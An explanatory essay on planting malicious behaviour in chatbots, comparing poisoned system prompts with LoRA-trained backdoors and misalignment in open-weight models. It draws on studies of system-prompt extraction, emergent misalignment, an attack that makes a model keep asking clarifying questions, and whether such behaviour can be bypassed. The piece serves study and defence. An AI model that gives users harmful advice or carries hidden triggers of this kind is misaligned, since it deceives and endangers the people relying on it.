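# Malicious behaviour trained into open-weight language models with LoRA, compared with malicious prompts

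## Two places to put malicious behaviour: the prompt and the weights

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and on the prompt, the text it receives. Anyone who wants to turn a model against its users can tamper with either.

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that helps staff with their computers. A new employee asks how long a password should be, and the chatbot recommends three characters because short passwords are easy to remember. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) use a three-character password as an example of "bad advice" in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, a study of whether people notice a misleading chatbot. They use the term for guidance that is coherent and contains no outright factual error, such as "a password is a type of dog", but harms whoever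 follows it. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the US standards agency's login rules, require at least 15 characters when the password is the only protection and at least eight when it is one of several factors.

One of the two ways to produce this chatbot is to write the advice into the system prompt, the text that the operator places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. The employee types only a question, but the model receives the operator's instructions followed by that question. Operators normally use system prompts for routine purposes, such as setting the tone or ruling out certain topics, but an added sentence about password length could be enough to change the answer. Prompt-level manipulation means making a model misbehave through text in its context, without changing its weights. The term also covers malicious text in a user's message or in a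 document the model reads.

A system prompt has its effect because models generally give it priority. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes the intended order of priority, from highest to lowest: the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's own earlier output, and the results of tools such as web search. Developers train models to follow this order, but nothing in the architecture enforces it. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) points out that all of this text reaches the model as one stream, so the model has to learn from training which parts are privileged and which are untrusted.

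The other way is to change the model itself. This is easiest with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. People often call these models open source, but the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves that term for releases that also include such things as source code, training data and documentation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that most publicly released frontier models come without their datasets or training pipeline. So a downloader typically gets the parameters, a very large file of numbers, but not the examples used to train them.

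Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, called the base model, on a smaller set of examples. Companies use it to adapt a model to, for instance, a local language or a specialised profession, but an attacker can use it to make the model give bad advice. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a fine-tuning method that takes relatively little compute, because it leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. The operator can load this correction on top of the base model from a separate file, called the adapter. Alternatively, someone can add it permanently to the base weights, which developers call merging. Either way, the model can give the three-character answer without an instruction in the prompt.

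The password adviser is an example of unconditional behaviour, because it gives bad advice whenever passwords come up. A backdoor is trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. If the help chatbot had a backdoor, most employees would get sound advice about passwords, and the few whose messages contained the trigger would get bad advice. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), also distinguishes attacks that depend on a condition in the input from changes that need no trigger. A tester who thought to ask a few questions about passwords would probably expose the unconditional behaviour but could miss a backdoor completely.

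### Who can see and change what

Four parties are involved. The attacker wants the bad advice to reach people. The operator, here the company's IT department, deploys the chatbot. The end user is the employee who asks the question. The auditor, who may work inside or outside the company, checks the system.

| | Malicious system prompt | Malicious weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Must write the operator's prompt, or get into the software that holds it | Can publish a model or adapter and wait for someone to download it |
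| Operator | Can read the text and delete it | Can open the file but cannot read the behaviour in it; can detach the adapter or replace the model |
| End user | Sees the conversation, and often nothing else; can reword, object or leave | Has the same view and the same options |
| Auditor | Needs the operator to hand over the prompt | Can test a copy of the weights, if it is the copy that the operator runs |

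For an operator, the main advantage of a prompt is that edits take effect immediately, which Neumann and colleagues contrast with retraining. They give the example of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which produced hate speech in July 2025. xAI attributed the episode to unauthorised changes to the system prompt, and revised the prompt several times within one week that month. An operator cannot remove a fault in the weights by deleting a sentence. Detaching an adapter is simple once the operator knows that it is to blame, but after merging there is no separate file to detach, and the operator needs a clean copy of the base model.

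The employee usually sees neither the prompt nor the weights. Most providers keep their system prompts confidential, and some instruct the model to refuse requests for them, but prompts can still be extracted. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues used an AI agent, steered by a human researcher, to try to extract a secret string from the system prompts of 363 models, and it succeeded with 296. An employee who obtained the help chatbot's prompt would find the malicious sentence if it were there. If the malicious behaviour had been trained into the weights, the employee would find a harmless prompt and might conclude that the chatbot was safe.

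Malicious prompts and malicious weights also tend to come from different attackers. With prompts, the simplest attacker is the operator. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reports an experiment with 502 participants that used system prompts to make chatbots try to draw personal information out of the people talking to them. The operator's ability to delete the prompt doesn't protect users when the operator is the attacker. An outsider has to get the malicious prompt into the application. In *System Prompt Poisoning*, Guo and Cai (2025) consider attackers who break into an application, exploit a weak software library or intercept a connection, as well as attackers who distribute applications that already contain the malicious prompt.

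When the malicious behaviour is in the weights, the attacker can be a stranger with no access to the company's systems. Li and colleagues sort attackers by what they can access: the training data, the weights, a site where people share adapters, or a commercial fine-tuning service that accepts uploaded examples. Someone who shares a malicious adapter needs no control over the victim's own training, and the IT department that installs it may do so in good faith. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, warn that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Tse and colleagues add that a correction helps only where developers who have built on the model choose to adopt it.

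Auditors can examine open weights without the developer's permission. But an auditor who downloads and thoroughly tests the public base model will find nothing wrong if the bad advice is in the company's system prompt. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) argues that audits should include system prompts. It also describes an obstacle to this in commercial services, where the model's developer and the companies that deploy it often add separate layers to the prompt, and a company may be unable to see what the others added. An operator who runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids most of this problem, but if it writes no system prompt, the chat template can still supply default instructions. This template is a script shipped with the model that arranges system, user and assistant text into the model's input.

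Access to the weights also varies. Some defenders have all the weights, some have only the adapter, and others see only the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or only the finished reply. An auditor who sees only the finished reply has little advantage over the employee beyond more time and the chance to ask more questions.

### Three senses of persistence

Researchers describe both kinds of attack as persistent, but they use the word differently. Guo and Cai call a poisoned system prompt persistent because it can affect all later conversations, while leaving the model itself intact. Li and colleagues, whose survey excludes prompt-only attacks, call a behaviour persistent if it remains after further fine-tuning, merging or attempted repair.

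In notation adapted from Guo and Cai, f(M, s, x) is the reply that a model M produces to a user's message x under a system prompt s. The prompt route replaces s and keeps M, while the weight route replaces M and can leave s unchanged. One can then ask whether the malicious behaviour persists when M, s or x changes.

A behaviour persists across wordings if it stays the same when the user's message, x, changes but the model and system prompt do not. For example, the behaviour persists if the chatbot recommends three-character passwords whether the employee asks for "a good password length", asks in French, or objects that their previous employer required fifteen characters.

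Persistence across contexts is about s. The attacker may have trained the model on examples that all began with one system prompt, and the company then installs another. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, have a measure for this, which they call narrowness. They score how strongly the behaviour shows under the system prompt used in training, score it again under a range of others (leaving out any that ask for the behaviour outright), and subtract:

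narrowness = score under the training prompt − average score under the other prompts

In an invented example, a model that gave bad advice in 90% of its answers under the training prompt and in an average of 20% under other prompts would have a narrowness of 70 percentage points. A low figure is harder to interpret, because the behaviour may appear under every prompt or the model may have barely learned it. The measure does not apply neatly to a malicious system prompt, because the attack is part of s and replacing s removes it. One can only test whether the attack still works when someone adds other instructions around it.

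The third sense, persistence across later changes to the weights, is about M. The operator might fine-tune the downloaded model on the company's own documents, merge it with another adapter, or train it specifically to undo suspected damage. A malicious prompt is not stored in the weights, so these changes can't remove it, although a retrained model might well respond differently to the same text.

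A behaviour that withstands one kind of change may not withstand another. It could persist through every rewording a tester tries and still disappear after routine fine-tuning. Another behaviour could survive fine-tuning but appear only under the system prompt it was trained with. An experiment that varies only the questions therefore tests only robustness to rewording, however "deeply embedded" the behaviour may seem.

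### The claim that training is harder to bypass

The claim to be tested is that behaviour trained in with LoRA is harder to bypass than behaviour set by a prompt. Bypassing a manipulated model means getting correct behaviour from it anyway, by rewording the question, giving a counter-instruction or adding a defensive system prompt. Lit and colleagues give this claim as their reason for fine-tuning their malicious chatbot instead of simply prompting it. They argue that clever user inputs can get round a prompt, whereas LoRA modifies the weights directly and makes the behaviour "more robust and harder to bypass", however users phrase their questions. Their experiment did not test this claim, because it compared a benign fine-tuned model with a malicious fine-tuned one and had no chatbot that was malicious by prompt alone.

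Malicious behaviour trained into a model's weights is plausibly harder to override than behaviour requested in a prompt, because a prompted instruction has to compete with the other text in the prompt, while altered weights act on any input. But a model's ordinary good behaviour is also trained into its weights, and malicious prompts work only because text can sometimes override that training. Text might override malicious training too, so putting the behaviour in the weights doesn't guarantee that it will persist.

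The difficulty of bypassing malicious behaviour also depends on who is trying. An operator who finds a malicious system prompt can delete it, which is obviously easier than repairing a model, but the claim is about bypass rather than removal. The harder cases are the employee, who cannot delete anything, and the operator who has doubts about a downloaded model and tries to control it with a careful system prompt.

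A direct test would take two copies of the same base model, make one give bad advice through a prompt and the other through LoRA training, and test both with the same rewordings and counter-instructions. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. The experimenter would need to measure it both before and after trying to bypass the manipulation, because otherwise a manipulation that was weak from the start would look like one that is easy to bypass.

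## How a LoRA adapter changes what a model says

A language model converts text into numbers before doing anything else with it. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and in each layer the model multiplies it by several weight matrices. These are large grids of numbers, and they hold most of the model's weights. Full fine-tuning can adjust every number in the grids. LoRA instead adds a correction to each chosen matrix, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, defined as follows:

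W' = W + (α/r)BA

- W is the original matrix, with d rows and k columns, and W' is the matrix that the adapted model uses in its place.
- A is a wide, flat matrix with r rows and k columns.
- B is a tall, narrow matrix with d rows and r columns, so the product BA has the same shape as W.
- r is the rank, the number of independent directions in which the correction can change W.
- α is a constant that sets the strength of the correction. Dividing it by r reduces the need to retune the training when someone tries a different rank.

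At the start of training, B contains only zeros, so BA is zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like its base. Training then changes A and B but not W.

LoRA trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning because it trains two smaller matrices, B and A, instead of the full matrix. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 numbers, and full fine-tuning can change all of them. At rank 16, B and A each have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so the adapter trains 131,072 numbers for this matrix, or 0.78% as many. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and adapting only some of the matrices.

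### One input through one layer

Suppose that a vector x, with 4,096 numbers, reaches this adapted matrix. The layer computes

output = Wx + (α/r)B(Ax)

The first term, Wx, is what the base model would have computed from the same x. To compute the second term, the layer multiplies x by A, reducing 4,096 numbers to 16. Each of the 16 measures how far x points in the direction given by one row of A. The layer then multiplies them by B to get 4,096 numbers again, scales the result and adds it to Wx. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that describes A as a feature extractor and B as the map from those features to the output.

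The original term Wx is still there in full, so whatever in W led the help chatbot to give sound advice about passwords remains after the attack, and the correction has to outweigh it. A prompt leaves the matrices alone and changes x, the vector they multiply. Since x appears in both terms, a user's counter-instruction could in principle strengthen the original response, weaken the correction, or do neither, so we can't tell from the formula alone whether trained behaviour is hard to bypass.

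### A two-dimensional example

The mechanism is easier to see with vectors of two numbers and a rank-1 correction. Let α = 1, so the scaling factor is 1, and let B be the column (0, 1) and A the row (1, 0). The product BA is a two-by-two matrix with a 1 in the lower left corner and zeros elsewhere. For an input x = (x₁, x₂), Ax is x₁, and the correction BAx is (0, x₁). For simplicity, let W be the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged.

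| Input x | Base output Wx | Correction BAx | Adapted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) | (0, 5) | (0, 0) | (0, 5) |
| (3, 5) | (3, 5) | (0, 3) | (3, 8) |
| (3, −1) | (3, −1) | (0, 3) | (3, 2) |
| (−2, 5) | (−2, 5) | (0, −2) | (−2, 3) |

The adapter changes the output whenever the input has a component along A, which here means a non-zero first number, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The correction is proportional to that component and always lies along B. The input's second number does not affect the correction, as the two middle rows show.

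If the first number in the input measures how strongly the text concerns passwords, and a higher second number in the output makes the model more likely to recommend a short password, then every question about passwords gets the shift, whatever else it contains. Asking in French or mentioning a previous employer doesn't change the shift as long as the model still represents the question as being about passwords. This is why the help chatbot's unconditional behaviour persists across different wordings.

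Suppose instead that the first number is zero in almost all text and rises only when some rare signal appears. B, the size of the adapter and the harm it does can all stay the same, but the behaviour is now a backdoor. For any question without the signal, the adapted output equals the base output, so ordinary test questions can miss the backdoor. The formula has no separate part for a trigger. In this example, an unconditional behaviour and a backdoor differ only in how often the feature that A detects appears.

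A real model has dozens of layers with non-linear steps between them, and an adapter usually modifies many matrices at once, so a shift in an early layer changes the input to every later one. Features rarely correspond to a single number in the vector. A question about printers may have a small component along the "password" direction, and the behaviour then appears in answers on subjects the attacker didn't intend to affect. A backdoor can also depend on a combination of features that no single layer detects.

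Even so, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to the simple picture in a full-sized model. It studies a harmless effect in which a "teacher" model, told to love a certain animal, writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model fine-tuned on those sequences sometimes comes to favour the same animal. In one test with a Qwen model and a rank-32 adapter, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given the system prompt used in training, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning. The figure was 12.9% with an empty system prompt and 19.9% with a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT.

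Nief and colleagues then switched the adapter on and off at individual tokens. For two other animals, applying the correction only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt reproduced most of the effect. Applying it everywhere except at that word removed the effect. The correction had become tied to the model's name, which appeared in every training example, although nobody had designed it as a trigger. An attacker who trains an adapter under one system prompt could therefore unintentionally make the behaviour depend on wording in that prompt, and the operator might accidentally remove the behaviour by writing a different one.

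### Merging

An operator can keep the adapter as a separate file and compute the two terms side by side, or can calculate W' once, store it and discard A and B. Hu and colleagues recommend storing W' where speed matters, because a merged model takes no longer to reply than the base model. Separate adapters suit an operator with many tasks because they take less storage. Hu and colleagues estimate that a hundred customised versions of GPT-3 would need about 354 gigabytes as one base model with a hundred adapters, and 35 terabytes as a hundred full models.

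Merging the adapter into the weights doesn't change the model's outputs, apart from rounding, because (W + (α/r)BA)x equals Wx + (α/r)BAx. But merging spreads the correction over all 16.8 million numbers in the matrix, so the operator no longer has a separate part to switch off.

Subtraction can still remove or isolate the adapter's change. Someone who kept the adapter can subtract (α/r)BA from W' to recover the original matrix, which Hu and colleagues suggest as a quick way to swap one task for another. Someone who has the exact base model can subtract W from W' to isolate the change, which also helps when investigating a suspect model. A company that downloaded only the merged model can do neither until it obtains the right base. If the publisher named the wrong base, or trained the model further after merging, the difference will also contain other changes.

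### Whether a low rank limits the harm

Hu and colleagues found that an adapter with a rank of one or two can be enough for ordinary tasks in GPT-3, where the full rank of a matrix is as high as 12,288. Harmful behaviour could need just as low a rank, so an adapter that trains less than 1% as many parameters as a matrix contains could still do a lot of damage.

Coalson, Fang and Hong (2026), in *Asking Forever*, tested this with an attack that trains models to keep asking the user clarifying questions instead of completing the task. Each reply looks polite and reasonable, but the model has to process the whole conversation again at every turn, which raises the operator's costs. The researchers trained rank-1 and rank-16 adapters for the open-weight models Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3-8B, and merged each adapter into the base weights. Another language model played the user and judged when the original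 question had been completely answered. The table shows the average number of replies the model needed, with conversations cut off after ten.

| Model and type of question | Unmodified | Rank 1 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, general | 1.1 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 1.0 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| Llama3-8B, general | 1.1 | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| Llama3-8B, mathematics | 1.0 | 8.3 | 8.6 |

Raising the rank from 1 to 16 added only 1.5–14.4% across the measures, which included the amount of text processed as well as the number of replies. The limit of ten replies left little room for a higher rank to show an advantage, so the small gain is only weak evidence that rank matters little. Even so, the rank-1 adapters clearly succeeded. In Llama3-8B, such an adapter trained about 0.03% of the parameters. This is still over two million numbers, because "rank 1" means one direction in each adapted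 matrix, and the researchers adapted every linear layer.

Coalson and colleagues also tried to bypass the behaviour. On general questions, Llama3-8B averaged 8.4 replies with the rank-16 adapter and 8.5 with a malicious system prompt that asked for the same behaviour. When the researchers placed five examples of direct answers before the conversation, the average fell to 1.8 for the prompted model but only to 7.0 for the trained one. A defensive system prompt, which told the model to answer fully and ask questions only when necessary, did not lower the trained model's average, which was 8.7. The study gives no result for the defensive system prompt against the malicious one. The comparison supports the claim that training is harder to bypass than a prompt, but it covers only one behaviour in one model, with simulated users.

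Prolonging a conversation is a simple habit that applies to every question, which may be why a single direction per matrix is enough to produce it. Broad misalignment looks more demanding. In "emergent misalignment", a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful material, such as computer code with hidden security flaws, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In 2025 Turner and colleagues produced this effect with a rank-1 adapter. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, using risky financial advice as the training material, and compared a single rank-1 adapter with a rank-32 adapter applied to all the target matrices. With both, the share of misaligned answers to eight harmless questions jumped once training on the risky advice began.

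They also caution that how easily they could reverse or restore the misalignment depended heavily on superficial properties of the data, such as whether the safe answers were longer than the risky ones. The misaligned models gave harmful answers to innocent questions, as the help chatbot does, but a standard test showed no strong change in their compliance with harmful requests.

A lower LoRA rank can make the harm broader. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code at four ranks and asked each version the same kind of unrelated questions. The share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Full fine-tuning on the same data gave about 0.3%. The tendency to write insecure code, which the training taught directly, rose unevenly with rank.

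One proposed explanation is that the base model already contains a direction associated with a generally malicious character. A LoRA correction limited to very few directions can fit the training examples most easily by strengthening that character, while a correction with more directions can learn the narrow skill separately. Measurements of the weights gave this some support. The changes from LoRA training on insecure code lay along the "malicious" direction more than three times as strongly as chance would predict, while those from full fine-tuning stayed close to the chance level.

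This pattern does not always hold. Drake and Eberstadt found no such peak at low ranks in the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model, where misalignment from insecure code stayed at or below about 2%. When they fully fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, about 22% of its answers were misaligned. Rao and colleagues trained a rank-1 adapter on financial advice that was also openly harmful, and it produced clear misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter model. The content of the training examples seems to matter at least as much as the adapter's rank.

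Nief and colleagues found that the preference for an animal was strongest at intermediate ranks, which differed from animal to animal, and disappeared with full fine-tuning. They also split the learned correction BA into separate directions, ordered by size. At ranks below 64, the largest direction alone reproduced most of the effect. An adapter with several directions may therefore carry its unwanted behaviour mainly in one of them and use the rest for other things.

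### When LoRA is harder to poison

Liang and colleagues, however, found LoRA more robust than full fine-tuning to backdoors but less robust to untargeted poisoning. In their setting, the victim trains the model, and the attacker can only tamper with some of the training examples. A backdoor attack adds a trigger to a few examples and changes their labels to the attacker's chosen answer. Untargeted poisoning flips labels at random to make the model perform worse.

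Their theory compares how individual training examples push the weights. The push from one example is its gradient, and the neural tangent kernel measures how far two pushes agree:

K(x, x') = ∇F(x) · ∇F(x')

Here x and x' are two examples, F is the model's output, and ∇F is the gradient with respect to the weights being trained. Learning from one example affects what the model learns from the other when the value is large, and has little effect when it is near zero.

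For a single layer, let z and z' be the input vectors for the two examples. Under full fine-tuning, the layer's contribution to the kernel is z · z', which compares all 4,096 numbers. Under LoRA it is (Az) · (Az'), which at rank 16 compares only the 16 numbers left after multiplying by A. Two inputs can therefore differ in 4,080 independent directions without affecting the comparison.

A backdoor requires low entanglement, because the model has to keep behaving normally on clean examples while it learns to behave differently on those with the trigger. Having fewer directions available makes the two behaviours harder to separate, which helps protect against backdoors. But it also makes the model more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, because when entanglement is high, each wrong label also worsens the model's answers to correctly labelled examples.

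The main experiments used BERT-large, an older and much smaller language model, on six tasks that each had two possible answers, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, and repeated each training run five times. Under backdoor attacks, LoRA performed up to 30% better than full fine-tuning on some tasks and about the same on one. Under random label flipping, LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning, and the gap widened as the share of wrong labels grew. As predicted, lower ranks within LoRA resisted backdoors better, but on the film reviews a rank below 16 made the model markedly more vulnerable to wrong labels.

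LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning in resisting backdoors nearly disappeared in a model that generates text. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B on data containing one of three known backdoors, each meant to make the model answer requests that it should refuse. The attack success rate was 85–89% with LoRA and 87–93% with full fine-tuning. All six percentages are consistent with a test set of 99 prompts, which would mean the two methods differed by only two to six answers per backdoor. An operator is hardly safer with a backdoor that works 85% of the time than with one that works 91% of the time.

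These findings are compatible with the rank-1 attacks because the attackers differ. Liang and colleagues study how easily a few poisoned examples affect a model that someone else is training for an honest purpose. Coalson and colleagues' attacker chooses all the examples, trains the adapter and can check that it works before publishing it. A narrow correction makes it harder to add a second behaviour alongside the intended one, but an attacker who trains the adapter can use all of it for the malicious behaviour.

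The theory also treats the network as infinitely wide, a simplification that matters more for a determined attacker. Under this assumption, the kernel stays constant during training and A keeps the properties of its random starting values. A random set of 16 directions will probably miss most features that could serve as a trigger. In practice, training changes A as well as B, and Liang and colleagues suggest this as a reason why their prediction about how the starting values affect untargeted poisoning did not hold up well. Someone who controls the training can keep adjusting A until it picks out the feature they want. In the two-dimensional example, one direction was enough because it matched the relevant feature.

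When a company fine-tunes a model on data it doesn't fully trust, choosing a low rank may protect slightly against backdoors but make the model less resistant to bad labels. A low rank gives no protection to a company that downloads a finished adapter.

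## How malicious prompts work and where they give way

A malicious system prompt changes the vectors that the model's weight matrices multiply, but not the matrices themselves. Suppose the help chatbot's system prompt includes the sentence "Recommend passwords of three characters", and an employee asks, "How long should a password be?" The software puts the system prompt and the question, in that order, into one sequence of tokens. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector.

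From each token, the layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of token i with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and converts the results into shares that add up to 1:

share of token j = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(qᵢ · kᵣ)

Here qᵢ is the query of token i and kⱼ is the key of token j. The sum runs over all the tokens that token i can draw on, and the formula omits a constant scaling factor. The output for token i is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its share.

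When the model is about to name a length, the word "three" in the system prompt may get a large share of its attention, which makes "three" a more likely next word. The model adds the chosen word to the sequence and repeats the process, using the system prompt again for each word of the reply. If the operator deletes the malicious sentence, its keys and values are absent from the next conversation, and it no longer affects the model because it never changed the weights.

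The employee's words go through the same calculation, so if the employee objects that three characters sounds unsafe, the objection also gets a share of the attention.

### What a prompt cannot change

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, asked how far text placed before a question can change how a model handles it. They studied prefix-tuning, which puts learned vectors instead of words in front of the input at every layer. Many prefixes correspond to no possible text, but every system prompt corresponds to some prefix, so the limits on prefixes also apply to prompts.

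Take a prefix of one token that receives a share α of the attention. The shares must still add up to 1, so all the others shrink by the same factor, 1 − α, and the output of the attention step changes from t to

t' = αv + (1 − α)t

where v is the value of the prefix token. Suppose that without a system prompt the last word of the employee's question gave 60% of its attention to "password" and 40% to "how". If the prompt takes half the attention, these shares fall to 30% and 20%, but the ratio is still three to two. No prompt can reverse it within that layer. Fine-tuning can, because it can change the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

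The result assumes that the prompt has not changed the question's vectors before they enter the layer. For ordinary text, this is true only in the first layer. By the second, the prompt has altered those vectors, so the attention among the question's own words can change, though Petrov and colleagues show that it changes in a more restricted way than under fine-tuning. Their main claim in a 2023 version was that prompting and prefix-tuning are "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, but they softened this to "potentially less expressive" in the published abstract.

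Their experiments used very small models. One had learned to sort ten digits into ascending order. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort them into descending order with 85% accuracy, while a prefix achieved 0%. Prefixes did much better when the model already had the skill. In a model that had learned four tasks and chose among them at random, a prefix could select any of them with at least 90% accuracy. In a deeper model with the same four skills, a prefix combined two of them (sorting and adding one) with 93% accuracy, but a prefix for a new task, counting how often each number occurred, reached only 1%. In a four-layer model, a rank-1 LoRA learned the counting task with 92% accuracy, while a prefix with the same number of trained parameters got 0%.

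A model needs no new skill to give bad password advice. It can already write "three characters", so the prompt only has to bring out an answer the model would otherwise rarely give. Petrov and colleagues argue similarly that if prompts can only bring out existing abilities, the success of prompts that defeat safety training suggests that the training hid the unwanted abilities rather than removing them. LoRA's extra power matters when an attacker wants something the base model cannot do, but the base model can already give weak security advice and ask endless clarifying questions.

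Petrov and colleagues left open how far their limits apply to large models, and later results are mixed. In the *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) experiments, prefixes considerably changed attention patterns in large language models but still performed poorly. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that even a single attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate a broad class of smooth functions if it receives the right soft prompt, which is a series of freely chosen vectors. A system prompt has to be written in words, so this proof may not apply to it.

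In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that no model with fixed weights can solve every task through a prompt made of words if the prompt's length grows at most polynomially with the length of the answers. They also proved that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. But an attacker doesn't need the best prompt, and can write one that is good enough in a minute.

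*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives a simple example of something that prompts cannot do. A network learns to predict flips of coins that may have any bias, and then has to predict flips of a coin that is one of two known types. No prompt, even one made of learned vectors, can make it do this optimally. Example flips in the prompt steer the network towards a single bias, but the task requires it to allow for two. Fine-tuning is more flexible because it can change how the network updates its predictions.

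### A prompt as a temporary change to the weights

A prompt and an adapter look more alike in an account by Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*. After the attention step, each layer passes the result through a small network, and W is the first weight matrix in that network. For one token, let t be the output of attention without the system prompt and δ the change that the prompt makes to it. With the prompt, the network computes W(t + δ). It would get exactly the same result without the prompt if its matrix were W + ΔW, where

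ΔW = (Wδ)tᵀ / ‖t‖²

Multiplying ΔW by t gives Wδ, the missing part. ΔW is the product of one column and one row, so it has rank 1, like the smallest possible LoRA correction. Many other matrices would also work, but this one changes W least.

The two-dimensional example shows how this update differs from an adapter. Suppose W is again the identity matrix and the prompt adds (0, 3) to the attention output of every token. The upper row of ΔW is then always zero, and the lower row depends on the token.

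| Token's t | Lower row of ΔW | Change to this token |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | (0.26, 0.44) | (0, 3) |
| (3, −1) | (0.90, −0.30) | (0, 3) |

Each update works only for its own token. The first update would add about 0.35 to the second token instead of 3. The adapter from the earlier example, a single fixed matrix whose lower row is (1, 0), works for both tokens. But it adds nothing to a token whose first number is zero, while the prompt adds 3 to that token too.

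A fixed change to the weights can therefore only approximate a prompt's effect. Dherin and colleagues did this by fitting one matrix to the updates for up to 100 sample queries. In a one-layer model, the fit to new queries improved as the sample grew.

The theorem covers any prompt, as long as t is not zero. For realistic networks, which have many layers and connections that skip over them, the equivalent change also includes a vector added to the output. Dherin and colleagues checked this version in a ten-layer model, where the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. The equivalence is purely mathematical, since the model never computes ΔW. Their experiments used models that fit straight-line relationships rather than language. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extended the theorem, again with a rank-1 update, but left models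 trained on language to future work.

Together, the two theories suggest why prompts might be easier to bypass than adapters. In Petrov and colleagues' formula for a one-token prompt in the first layer, δ = α(v − t), the temporary update δ is proportional to α, the prompt's share of the attention. Every word that the employee adds can reduce that share. An adapter's matrices don't depend on such a share, so added words don't weaken them in this way. This is a reason to expect a difference, but it doesn't prove one, because later layers can amplify a small shift or cancel a large one.

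### Conflict, long conversations and trained habits

The most detailed measurements of how reliably models follow system prompts come from tests with harmless prompts. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) based 14 test prompts on real ones from OpenAI's GPT Store and HuggingChat, two sites where people share customised chatbots. Each prompt contained rules that a judge could mark as kept or broken. They wrote 239 user messages by hand. Some complied with the rules and others conflicted with them, but none used technical tricks. One prompt instructed the model to help with sales emails and stay on that task. When the user asked for an email to Apple's chief executive about cancelling a television subscription, GPT-4o declined and Llama 3.1 8B wrote it.

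In another 504 cases, the model first saw 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, meant to distract it. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed with the researchers on 94% of a sample of 134. The table also includes System-Rules, an older test that Mu and colleagues adapted, in which users try to make the model break the rules of a game or a security task, sometimes with deliberate tricks. The table shows the percentage of cases passed.

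| Model | Handwritten | Distraction | System-Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 83.3 | 81.5 | 93.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.3 | 54.6 | 91.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.9 | 69.0 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 47.3 | 61.9 | 54.9 |
| The same Llama model after extra training | 66.9 | 81.0 | 83.2 |

The two unmodified open-weight models in the table failed more than half of the handwritten cases, without any attack. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may well do better. The handwritten set is also small, so most of its scores have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

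Prompts can fail even when nobody contradicts them. In another test, Mu and colleagues added between one and 20 rules of the form "if this happens, write that" to the system prompt of a text adventure game. Every model's pass rate fell towards zero as the rules accumulated. The real prompts in their collection averaged 5.1 rules, so an attacker who slips a sentence about passwords into a long system prompt can't be sure that the model will act on it.

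Long conversations weaken prompts too. Mu and colleagues found that examples of an unrelated task distracted their retrained Llama model more when spread over several turns than when put in one message, and more turns made the problem worse. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* offers a partial explanation: a prefix tends to get a small share of the attention when the input is long in comparison. If all tokens got equal attention, a 50-token system prompt would get half of it in a 100-token conversation and 1% in a 5,000-token one. Real models don't divide attention equally, and training can teach them to favour the system prompt, so the actual decline may be much slower.

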